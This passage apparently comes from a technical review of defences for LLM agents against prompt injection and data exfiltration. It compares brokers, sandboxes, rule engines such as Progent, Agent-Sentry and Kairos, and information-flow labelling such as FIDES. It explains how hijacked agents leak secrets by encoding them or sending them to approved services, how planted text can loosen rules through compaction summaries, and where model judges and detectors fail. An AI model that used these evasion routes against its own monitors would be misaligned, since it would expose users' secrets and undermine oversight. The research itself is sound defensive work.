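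They then built a scanner that removed separators and reversed several common encodings. It stopped all the disguises it was designed for. But when they used ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, the secret leaked every time. They could add ROT13 to the scanner, but an attacker could then switch to another encoding. There are many to choose from, and GPT-4o correctly produced five of the six they asked for. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that scanners for known secrets will also let through a message that hides a key in its spaces.

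Singh and Srinivasa tried a rule that applied regardless of the secret's form. Once the agent had asked to read `.env`, the harness refused every later web request and shell command. This stopped the encoded leaks, but it also stopped a legitimate version of the task, in which the agent read `.env` to check the project's settings and then tried to upload an encoded copy of a public file. Both legitimate runs used up their ten responses without finishing. The rule did not track which file the upload came from. Labels that follow data through a computation could do this.

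### Allowing only a fixed message

A broker can also specify exactly what the agent may send. Singh and Srinivasa tested this on the same pair of tasks. The legitimate report had a short status line, optionally followed by a Base64 copy of the public file. The attack replaced the public file with `.env`.

The first version accepted only four exact strings, which covered the report with and without the encoded file, and with and without a final line break. It rejected both attacks, but also both legitimate reports. The project's README showed the line break between the two parts as a backslash followed by the letter "n", as is common in code. The agent copied those two characters instead of starting a new line, so its harmless report didn't match any of the four strings.

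The second version normalized the message before checking it. It treated several ways of writing a line break as equivalent and ignored line breaks within the encoded text. The decoded text still had to match the public file exactly. This version rejected both attacks and accepted both legitimate reports. (In a previous attempt with the same limit on responses, one of the legitimate runs had ended before the agent tried to publish anything.)

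The first version therefore failed because of formatting, not because checking content necessarily blocks legitimate work. But the normalized rule was tested in only four runs, and Singh and Srinivasa designed it after seeing why the first version failed. It also works only if someone knows the permitted message in advance. A service that receives only "build passed" or "build failed" could use such a rule. Writing one for a weekly work report would be much harder, because the agent chooses the words and could hide a secret in them.

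### A scanner, a model judge and OpenShell

The guard in the main test was deliberately simple, so Singh and Srinivasa ran another 80 trials with more elaborate software. For the sandbox, they used NVIDIA's OpenShell. According to *Airlock* (2026), OpenShell intercepts each of an agent's network calls and passes it to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which checks the call against a policy, adds any credentials and opens the connection. The policy can restrict the host, the type of web request and the path on the server, according to *Steerability via constraints* (2026). Singh and Srinivasa's strict policy denied all network access.

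The guard was SafeAgents, which examines the model's proposed tool calls before the agent receives them. It has a scanner with 131 checks and a language model that acts as a judge. The scanner blocks a call if it finds a serious problem and can send less serious findings to the judge. If the scanner finds nothing, the call goes ahead without reaching the judge.

| Arrangement | Harmful attack runs, of those scored | Unscored attack runs | Legitimate tasks completed |
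|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive OpenShell policy only | 10/12 | 0 | 4/4 |
| SafeAgents with the permissive policy | 4/8 | 4 | 4/4 |
| Strict OpenShell policy only | 0/12 | 0 | 2/4 |
| SafeAgents with the strict policy | 0/9 | 3 | 2/4 |
| SafeAgents with the strict policy and a broker | 2/7 | 5 | 4/4 |

The sandbox again stopped attacks that the guard missed. In one, the agent tried to write to a protected file through an alias. SafeAgents on its own allowed the write, but the strict OpenShell policy blocked it. The broker again restored the legitimate uploads but also let secrets out. Both leaks contained the whole `.env` file in Base64.

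Singh and Srinivasa left 12 runs unscored because the judge reached its limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving a readable verdict. SafeAgents then blocked the call as a precaution, but a block caused by an error doesn't show that the judge recognised an attack.

If all 12 unscored runs had been harmful, the number of harmful runs would have been 8 of 12 for SafeAgents alone, 3 of 12 with the strict policy and 7 of 12 with the broker. The true numbers are probably lower, because SafeAgents blocked the calls on which the judge failed. Singh and Srinivasa later replayed all 18 calls that had reached the judge, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The judge finished every time, used at most 420 tokens and returned a block verdict for every call. A larger token limit would therefore have fixed the errors, but the replay doesn't show how often the judge would block harmless calls.

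A working judge would not have stopped the two leaks through the broker. The scanner found nothing wrong with either request, so neither reached the judge.

Detectors that read incoming text did no better in a separate check. PromptGuard 2 and Protect AI's detector flagged none of the files from 19 attack tasks, though both flagged three obvious jailbreaks. The detectors read only the first 512 tokens of each set of files, so they may not have seen all the planted text.

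### How much these tests can show

All of these tests used one small model, a compressed version of Google's Gemma with about eight billion parameters, run on a local computer. Singh and Srinivasa wrote the tasks, the attacks and the broker themselves. They had already tried the tasks in earlier tests and have not yet released their full data.

The attacks were also easier to resist than those of a determined attacker. Nobody revised the planted text after a failure. With no controls, 24 of the 36 attack runs in the main test caused no harm, so the defences had little to stop in most runs. Even if the runs were independent, zero harmful runs in 36 would be compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 8% on these tasks. They were not independent, because the two repeats of each task used the same files and the model's least random setting. Repeats could still produce different results.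 In an earlier 300-run version of the test, the content check let through one leak on the same task, compared with two in the main test.

The percentages therefore don't measure how often a deployed agent would leak a secret. A stronger model might ignore the planted paragraph much more often. The finding about destinations is firmer because it depends on how the broker works. A broker that checks only addresses will forward a secret to an approved service whenever a hijacked agent tries to send it there, whichever model runs the agent.

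### Other experiments on layered defences

Some results seem to contradict this finding. *Silent Egress* reports that a list of approved domains blocked every leak in 30 runs, although the agent attempted one each time. With a warning in the system prompt and markers around outside text, 56.7% of attacks still succeeded. Rahman and Kim also report no leaks with a list of approved destinations.

Both experiments tested an easier case. The attacker in *Silent Egress* used a domain that was obviously outside the list, and Rahman and Kim counted a leak only if the secret went to an untrusted host. *Silent Egress* warns that attackers could send data through a compromised but approved domain. Rahman and Kim did not test a secret that is allowed to go to one host but not another, which they describe as the harder and more realistic case. A list of destinations can work well if every service on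 it is allowed to receive the secret, but that was not true in the status-report task.

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found evidence that a sandbox can catch much of what a rule-based guard misses. Jing tested 117 disguised commands, such as an attempt to reach a protected file by spelling its path differently. With no controls, 98.3% succeeded. A full set of rules and approvals reduced this to 30.8%, and adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. Jing counted a command that needed approval as a success for the attacker, assuming that a hijacked agent might approve its own request.

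The sandbox also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate operations, although the rules had blocked none. Each policy was reasonable alone, but an operation had to satisfy both, and only the rules allowed writes to a temporary folder.

Jing's work also shows why effects matter more than decisions. The 7.7% figure came from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant commands in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The totals nearly matched, but the simulation was often wrong about individual commands. It treated a sandbox that blocked writing to a file as also blocking its deletion, but the real sandbox let the agent delete a file on another drive.

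*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two pairs of defences that each reduced attack success to zero. The first combined a warning in the prompt with a keyword filter. The second required a confirmation recorded by the platform for each high-risk action and checked the action's details, such as the recipient, against fixed limits. The prompt warning stopped the agent from completing any of 20 legitimate tasks under the first pair, while it completed all 20 under the second.

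Yin also let attackers revise their text over seven rounds. Attacks eventually succeeded 83.3% of the time against the keyword filter alone and 30% of the time against the fixed limits alone. None got past the confirmation requirement because the attacker could not write to the platform's record, although the model proposed the malicious action in 83.3% of cases. The confirmation requirement would help less in the status-report task because the user did ask for the upload, so a confirmation that names only the action and the recipient would also cover a report containing a secret.

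## Trials of rules that check each action

The fixed limits in Yin's experiment are an example of deterministic rules on actions. Such a rule names a tool and the argument values allowed for it, and ordinary code outside the model checks each proposed call against the rule. A rule can allow an action the attacker wants or block one the user needs, so the results depend on how well the rules were chosen.

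Three recent systems set the rules for checking an agent's actions in different ways. Progent has a language model write rules for each task, Agent-Sentry learns limits from earlier runs, and Kairos uses a short hand-written list of trusted sources and leaves doubtful cases to a second model.

### A rule for the status report

For the status-report task, a developer could write this rule about web requests:

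`allow http_post when service == "reporting"`

The harness refuses any web request that matches no rule.

| Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the report to the reporting service | Allowed |
| Send `.env` to the attacker's server | Refused |
| Send the report and `.env` to the reporting service | Allowed |
| Run a script that contacts the attacker's server | Outside the rule |

The rule checks only the destination, so it allows the leak to the reporting service. It does not apply to the script because a shell command is a different tool and needs its own rule or a sandbox around whatever it starts.

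A rule limiting the body to fixed messages, like the one Singh and Srinivasa tested, would stop that leak but suit only reports with predictable wording. Another rule could forbid reading `.env`, which a status report doesn't need. That rule fails if the agent reads the file under another name, as in Commey's attacks, or gets a task that does need the project's settings.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses rules of this form. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. The agent then gets an error message containing the user's task and an instruction to try another way.

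A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has read anything else, so an attacker who controls only documents can't influence this step. But the request often doesn't contain enough information. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed, and the first rules allow only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, which takes three more tools. One of those emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent therefore encounters both the legitimate reason to widen the rules and the malicious one in tool results.

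Progent checks every policy update with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a tool call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would refuse. If there is no such call, the update is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other update is an expansion, which needs approval. Changing the permitted recipient from Alice to Eve counts as an expansion, although the rules still permit only one recipient.

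The permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if planted text has fooled the model that writes the updates. The model could still propose an update that removes a permission the task needs.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o running the agent and writing the rules. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. They chart the share of tasks completed, which Singh and Srinivasa give as 79.4% without Progent and 76.3% with it when there was no attack. Under attack, the share rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, probably because an agent that can't carry out the attacker's task is more likely to finish the user's. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one.

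The 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test that automatically approved every expansion of the rules, to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the result depended on how well GPT-4o judged what each task needed. When Shi and colleagues kept the first set of rules for the whole run, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. With a person reviewing the rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would reject any malicious address. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have little to read.

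Hempel and colleagues measured a higher attack success rate than Shi and colleagues did. When they ran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, 11.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 47.0% without a defence. Utility fell from 82.7% to 78.2%. Shi and colleagues had left out two injection tasks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because a dishonest hotel listing could do the same without planted instructions. Neither this omission nor the change of model clearly explains the difference.

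Shi and colleagues don't report how long Progent's extra model calls take or how much they cost. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent by routing the agent's traffic through a proxy, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent.

### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a system that learns an agent's normal behaviour from recorded runs, so nobody has to write rules about individual actions. For every argument in a tool call, the agent reports whether the value came from the user's request, a source the company controls or a source that outsiders can write to. An injected action usually has at least one value from an outside source, however the planted text is worded.

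Many legitimate actions do too, such as paying an invoice, so Agent-Sentry checks each action in up to three steps. It first compares the pattern of sources and earlier tool calls with past runs, and labels the action normal, malicious or ambiguous. For an ambiguous action, it looks up details such as recipients and account numbers in a list from past legitimate runs. If the action is still ambiguous, a language model decides whether it fits the user's request. Sequeira and Iqbal built two versions of the first step, a trained classifier and a set of rules that software derived from the recorded runs.

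Researchers tested Agent-Sentry by replaying recorded agent runs through it and counting those it would have stopped. AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, have too few tasks to learn from, so the researchers generated 757 more and recorded 5,380 runs by seven agents.

| Learned from | Tested on | Attacks blocked (classifier) | Legitimate runs allowed (classifier) | Attacks blocked (rules) | Legitimate runs allowed (rules) |
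|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Other runs on the new tasks | 96.8% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| New tasks | The benchmarks' own tasks | 90.9% | 64.4% | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| The benchmarks' own tasks | Other runs on the same tasks | 91.2% | 69.1% | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| The benchmarks' own tasks | The same runs it learned from | Not tested | Not tested | 94.3% | 95.1% |

(In the third row, the classifier also learned from a tenth of the new runs.)

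Sequeira and Iqbal's headline results for the two benchmarks, 94.3% and 95.1% (last row), measure only how well the rules describe the runs they were made from. The second row, where the classifier stopped more than a third of legitimate runs, is closer to what a company would see if its agent's work changed after training.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Progent's. The attack runs include only attacks that had already worked on the undefended agent, so the 3.2% miss rate is a share of those, not of all attempts. The utility figure is the share of recorded runs that Agent-Sentry allowed, and a replayed agent can't recover from a mistaken refusal.

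The checks add little delay. The judging model takes about 1.2 seconds per call, but the classifier version called it for only 3.1% of decisions on the new tasks, which added an average of 0.07 seconds per run. The rules version called it for 31% of decisions.

Agent-Sentry has two weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. First, the agent's own model reports where each value came from, and planted text may influence those reports. Agent-Sentry checks some of them against the documents, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that it still depends on the model's reports. Second, the judging model looks for commands in text that should only describe something, so it could miss a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in its account number.

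### Kairos

A rule about tool calls doesn't cover what a script does after it starts. Hempel and colleagues built Kairos, which runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and checks file changes and network requests as they leave the virtual machine. These reach Kairos's monitor in the same form whether a tool call or a script produced them.

Whoever deploys the agent writes a short policy file that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the services that may receive that data. Kairos blocks any effect that the policy forbids outright. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source and the policy allows the destination to receive the data. It holds everything else for a later decision.

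While Kairos holds an action for review, the agent continues working. Kairos writes held file changes to a copy that only the agent can see, and answers a held request with a stand-in reply. However, a request that fetches information needs an immediate decision, because the agent can't continue without the real answer. A second language model or a person later reviews the held effects together with the user's task and what the agent did next.

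The delay can reveal an action's purpose. In one example, a web page contains an instruction for the agent to install a Git hook, a script that Git runs with each commit. Many legitimate projects need hooks, so refusing them all would block useful work. Kairos holds the new file. When the agent makes a commit, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, and the attempt gives the second model good grounds for discarding the hook.

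In the status-report task, the policy could mark `.env` as sensitive and bar the reporting service from receiving its contents. Kairos would then hold a request that contained the password as written. It recognises sensitive data by comparing text, ignoring only differences in capitalisation and spacing, so it would miss a password encoded in Base64. If the user had named the service, Kairos would release the request with the encoded password without consulting the second model. Hempel and colleagues' security claim does not cover agents that deliberately disguise values, but planted text can include an instruction to encode a value, as it did in one of Singh and Srinivasa's tests.

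The table compares Progent and Kairos on three benchmarks. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks, in which the agent discovers what to do as it works. AutoDojo uses the adaptive attacker that Ma and colleagues built.

| Benchmark and agent's model | Measure | No defence | Progent | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | Attack success | 47.0% | 11.5% | 2.7% |
| | Legitimate tasks completed | 82.7% | 78.2% | 85.1% |
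| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | Attack success | 37.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| | Legitimate tasks completed | 53.3% | 6.7% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | Attack success | 52.4% | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| | Legitimate tasks completed | 66.7% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Hempel and colleagues ran all the AgentDojo tests themselves. For the other two benchmarks, they took the figures for Progent and for agents with no defence from the benchmarks' published results. They ran each configuration once, so small differences between the systems may be due to chance.

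The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so they did not test how well the virtual machine would contain a hostile agent. The results measure only the policy and the second model, under conditions that differ from real use. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that gave the monitor the name and arguments of each simulated tool call. In real use, the monitor would receive only file operations and network requests, which reveal less about what the agent is doing.

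In the AgentDojo runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the second model released all but one of the rest. Calls to the second model increased token use by 17.7%, or by 33.6% under attack. The virtual machine layer adds about two milliseconds to each file operation and one to each network request, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

Holding effects reduced task completion more on open-ended tasks under attack. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1% of users' tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, but those with two or more kept only 62%, because later steps often needed something that Kairos was still holding.

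### Fitting rules to the task

A person who knows the task can write very good rules. Shi and colleagues, who knew which tools to trust, wrote rules by hand that stopped every attack on Agent Security Bench, while the generated rules let 3.9% through. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people often make mistakes when they write them.

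Rules that have to cover many tasks are harder to write. Sequeira and Iqbal gave Progent one fixed set of rules for each agent instead of new rules for each task. On their new tasks, it blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of legitimate runs. For example, in some tasks the user wants to email Lily at lily.white@gmail.com, while in others the user wants to delete a calendar event and planted text tells the agent to email her. A fixed list of allowed addresses must either include hers and allow the attack, or leave it out and block the legitimate emails. Agent-Sentry can distinguish these cases because its judging model also reads the user's request.

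Progent's usual method avoids this problem by writing new rules for each request, but it has trouble when the request doesn't show what the task will involve. On AgentDyn, Progent completed only four of the 60 tasks, while the undefended agent completed 32. Hempel and colleagues note that Progent refuses to expand its rules when no person is there to approve the change, which would explain much of the loss. Automatic approval might have let the agent complete more tasks, but it would also have removed the guarantee.

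A Kairos policy describes sources and data instead of tasks, so one file can cover many requests. But the policy doesn't settle every case, and the second model has to decide the rest. The strict version of Kairos completed so few tasks because it didn't have that model.

A company using Agent-Sentry would not write rules, but it would have to update the recorded runs as its agents' work changed. If the new recordings included an undetected attack, Agent-Sentry could learn to treat it as normal.

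### Planted text that influences the rules

A rule checked by code can still be unreliable if the text used to write it is unreliable. Progent's first rules come from the user's request, but later updates draw on tool results that an attacker may have written. To limit this risk, Progent asks a model whether the latest tool call could justify an update before showing it the result. If the model says yes, it reads the result when it writes the new rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that planted text could loosen the rules at this point. The solver would detect the change, but that helps only if someone then rejects it.

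In long sessions, planted text can also get in through compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session nears the limit, the harness has a model summarise the earlier conversation and continues from the summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the harness inserted the summary as though the user had written it. A system like Progent reads the user's messages to find out what the user wants, so it could mistake planted text in the summary for the user's request.

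In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. A transaction record contains planted instructions to pay an attacker. Progent refuses the payment because the user only asked a question. When the agent's context is compacted into a summary, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then writes new rules from the summary, and those rules permit one transfer to the attacker's account.

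When GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries, attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent, compared with 33 without any defence. A repeat of the Progent test gave 26. The new rules named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary appeared as the user's message, but in none of 28 when the same text appeared as a tool result.

For these tests, Fei and colleagues had changed Progent to write new rules for each request. The original software writes rules once per session, from the first request, and those rules rarely suit the next one. In sessions with two requests and no attack, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with the original software and in 41 of 60 with the changed version. Developers whose agents handle long, varied sessions would therefore have a strong reason to make the same change.

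Better summaries solve only part of the problem. Newer models usually flagged planted commands as suspicious, and rules based on a flagged summary rarely named the attacker's account. But the models seldom flagged false information that looked like ordinary data. In one test, the user had already said which account should receive the rent, and an attacker's notice listed a different account without telling the agent to do anything. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, the new rules allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another, while rules based on the user's own words never allowed it.

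Leaving the attacker's account out of the summary isn't enough either. Of 410 banking policies written from such summaries, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer because the rule-writing model hadn't restricted the recipient. In 26 of 80 test runs with policies of this kind, the agent reread the planted text and made the payment.

Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any system that judges text without knowing who wrote it. Suppose a record contains an account number, and let *p*_L be the probability that the system allows a payment to that account when a legitimate source wrote the record. Let *p*_A be the same probability when an attacker wrote it. The decision depends only on the text, so

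*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A),

where *P*_L and *P*_A are the distributions of the text in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well an ideal observer could tell the distributions apart. If the attacker copies the format and typical values of real records perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system allows the forged account exactly as often as the real one. A better model can't change this because it has no further information to use.

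The remedy is to record who wrote what. The harness adds a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and carries the messages unchanged through every compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the rule-writing model receives only the tagged messages, complete and in order. If a message is missing, altered or out of place, the system blocks all actions. No attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked AgentDojo runs, and eight adaptive attacks on the tagging also failed.

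An attacker who tampers with the messages may still be able to stop the agent from working. The tags also don't help when the user relies on a document for a detail, as in "pay the bill in this file", unless the harness can verify who supplied the document.

### Adaptive attacks

Agent-Sentry has not faced an adaptive attack, even though two of its authors, Damianakis and Psounis, built one of the adaptive attack programs described earlier. Sequeira and Iqbal tried three fixed attack wordings, and Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of the attacks with each. This suggests that wording alone makes little difference, but a real attacker could also change which documents supply the values or imitate a normal sequence of actions.

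Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, again with automatic approval. One added a sentence telling the rule-writing model to permit the tools the attack needed, and another used AgentVigil, a program that searches for attack wording that works. All three raised the attack success rate only slightly.

Progent and Kairos have also been tested against AutoDojo's attacker. It succeeded in 7.7% of attacks against Progent and 8.8% against Kairos, a difference of about four attacks out of 389. Many of the attacks that succeeded against Kairos used tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document. They worked because the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

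Hempel and colleagues expect an attacker who knows more than the attacker in AutoDojo to do more damage, because it could write text tailored to the second model. Neither they nor Shi and colleagues report a search for attacks with as many attempts as Nasr and colleagues allowed against guardrails.

A low attack success rate on fixed attacks is stronger evidence when code refused the actions than when a model did. If no rule permits the attacker's account, rewording the planted text won't get the action approved, so the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules already allow. When a model decides, the evidence is as weak as it was for guardrails. This applies to Progent's updates under automatic approval, Agent-Sentry's judging model and the second model in Kairos. Agent-Sentry's judge handled only 3.1% of decisions in the main test, but an adaptive attacker would try to create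 the ambiguous cases that reach it.

The benchmarks also favour rules because most of their attacks involve an action clearly outside the user's task, such as a payment to a stranger. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Hempel and colleagues note that no existing benchmark includes an attack made up of individually legitimate steps. Sending a secret to the approved reporting service is an attack within the task's permissions, so the low attack success rates in these trials are little evidence of how often it would succeed.

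## Formal guarantees from tracking where data came from

A rule that checks a tool and its arguments can miss a secret sent to an approved address in an unfamiliar form. Information-flow control instead decides whether to allow an action by where the data came from. Software labels everything the agent reads, combines the labels when data mixes, and checks them before each action. The check doesn't depend on how an attacker words the planted text, so researchers can prove that some attacks fail whatever the model does. The proofs hold only if the labels and policies are right, and agents built this way complete fewer tasks.

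### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system built at Microsoft that gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label shows whether an attacker could have written the data. In its simplest form it has two levels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The confidentiality label shows who may see the data, and its two simplest levels are public (L, for "low") and secret (H, for "high"). The levels have an order, with the more restrictive one on top:

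T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H

Data derived from several sources gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the lowest label that is at least as high as each of the originals, so T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H. For example, a summary of a trusted and an untrusted document is untrusted. The two kinds of label combine separately, so (U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H).

A company can also use a list of permitted readers as the confidentiality label. The join of two labels is then the overlap between their lists. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

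A language model mixes all its input, so the safe choice is to label each output with the join of the labels on all the text in the model's context.

Each tool has a policy that sets the highest label it accepts for the context, π, and for each of its arguments, π₁ to πₙ. If the context has label ℓ and the arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the harness runs the call only if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*.

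*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Microsoft, says that two policies are enough for most purposes. The trusted-action policy allows a call only if the agent's context was trusted when it decided to make the call. The permitted-flow policy allows a call to send data only if every recipient may read it.

### The status report with labels

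In the status-report task, the README is untrusted because outsiders can edit it, but the reporting service is allowed to receive its contents. The `.env` file is trusted because the developer wrote it, but the service is not allowed to receive its contents. The table shows how the context label changes as the agent reads each text, and whether an upload at that point would satisfy each policy.

| Text the agent reads | Label of the text | Label of the context afterwards | Trusted-action policy | Permitted-flow policy |
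|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The README | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Violated | Satisfied |
| The `.env` file | Trusted, secret | Untrusted, secret | Violated | Violated |

Kolluri and colleagues allow a call to a tool that sends data if the call satisfies either policy. The agent could therefore upload an ordinary report after reading the README. Once the agent has also read `.env`, the harness blocks the upload. It still blocks the upload if the agent encodes the secret in Base64 or splits it in half, because the label stays the same.

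Accepting either policy also lets the developer send a secret on purpose. If the agent had read only the request and `.env`, the context would still be trusted, and the harness would allow the upload on the assumption that the developer wanted it. A company that doesn't want to assume this can require both policies.

### The cost of one untrusted read

A context label can only become more restrictive, so after the agent reads one web page or email from a stranger, the trusted-action policy blocks payments, calendar changes and all other consequential actions for the rest of the session. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on the AgentDojo benchmark, using GPT-4o and no attacks. Averaged over the benchmark's four environments, an ordinary agent completed about 84% of its tasks without labels and about 42% with labels and policies.

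Secrecy labels cause a similar problem. A legitimate status report may depend on a harmless setting in `.env`, but once the agent reads that file, everything it produces is labelled secret. For this reason, Singh and Srinivasa's rule against sending anything after reading `.env` blocked a legitimate upload.

A shell makes simple tracking even harder. To be safe, the result of a tool call must carry the join of the labels on everything the tool might have read. A shell command might have read any file the sandbox allows it to read, so if `.env` is one of them, the output of every command counts as secret, and so does any file the command might have changed. A coding agent would soon be unable to send anything unless the sandbox blocked access to the secret files or the tracking followed individual files inside the running program.

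### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to use untrusted text without letting it influence the choice of actions. The design has two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are as follows:

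1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller fetches it and reports back without revealing the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

Instructions in the email can hijack the quarantined model, but that model can only return text. The privileged model receives the names of the variables but not their contents, so its context stays trusted. Willison allowed one exception, for answers the controller can check against a fixed list, such as an email's category.

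Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and it fails if a single mistake passes untrusted text to the privileged model. An attacker could also use a summary to persuade the user to copy private data into the attacker's website.

The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. If the privileged model uses the quarantined model to find an email address in a document and then sends a file to that address, whoever wrote the document can supply their own address. Willison later added that CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, addressed a flaw in his proposal. Labeling individual arguments is one way to protect these values, because a policy can then require a trusted address while accepting an untrusted message.

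### How FIDES works

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, combines labels with the two-model design. It hides data from the planning model only if showing it would raise the context label. When a tool returns an email, for example, the planning model may still see a trusted timestamp, while FIDES replaces the untrusted subject and body with variable names.

Some tasks can't be planned without information from untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and to add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can do this as follows:

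1. The planning model calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the untrusted text in variables.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model looks at the answer. The answer comes from untrusted text, but a policy may accept it because it contains only one bit of information.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
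5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that variable. FIDES looks up the variable's value and label, checks the policy, and runs the call if it passes.

To support step 3, FIDES adds the data's type to its label. The types have their own order, from yes-or-no answers through choices from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted free text, which could contain new instructions. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, so the agent may add a meeting that nobody requested.

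The planning model can also open a variable and read all of it, but this raises the context label and restricts later actions.

In the status-report task, FIDES would keep the README in a variable and have the quarantined model summarise it. The planted paragraph would never reach the planning model, so it would not prompt the model to open `.env`, and the upload would go ahead. FIDES would help less if the developer had asked the agent to follow the steps in the contributors' guide. The planning model would then have to read the guide, and the trusted-action policy would block most of the steps.

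### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because the planning model sometimes opened a variable that contained planted text. With the checks on, they counted no successful attacks against FIDES or any other design they tried.

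The result of zero is less surprising because the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so every attack was correctly labelled. The test shows that the software enforced its policies on these attacks, but it doesn't show that a company would label its own data correctly.

The result of zero successful attacks also depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on. After reading such cases, Costa and colleagues excluded actions that the policies had blocked or deliberately allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of a text.

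The table gives the share of legitimate tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. The last column covers the tasks that can't be planned without seeing what the tools return.

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Tasks whose plan depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
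| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES recovered some of the lost work, but not in the travel environment. Many of the travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as they reveal no private data, so the ordinary agent lost no work there. GPT-4o also made mistakes with variables, such as confusing their names. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the travel result for FIDES rose from 41% to 68%.

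Even a better model can't complete every task, because the policy deliberately blocks the many banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and do what it says. These tasks resemble the open requests on which Ma and colleagues' attacks worked best, so this design gives up much of the work that is most dangerous to delegate.

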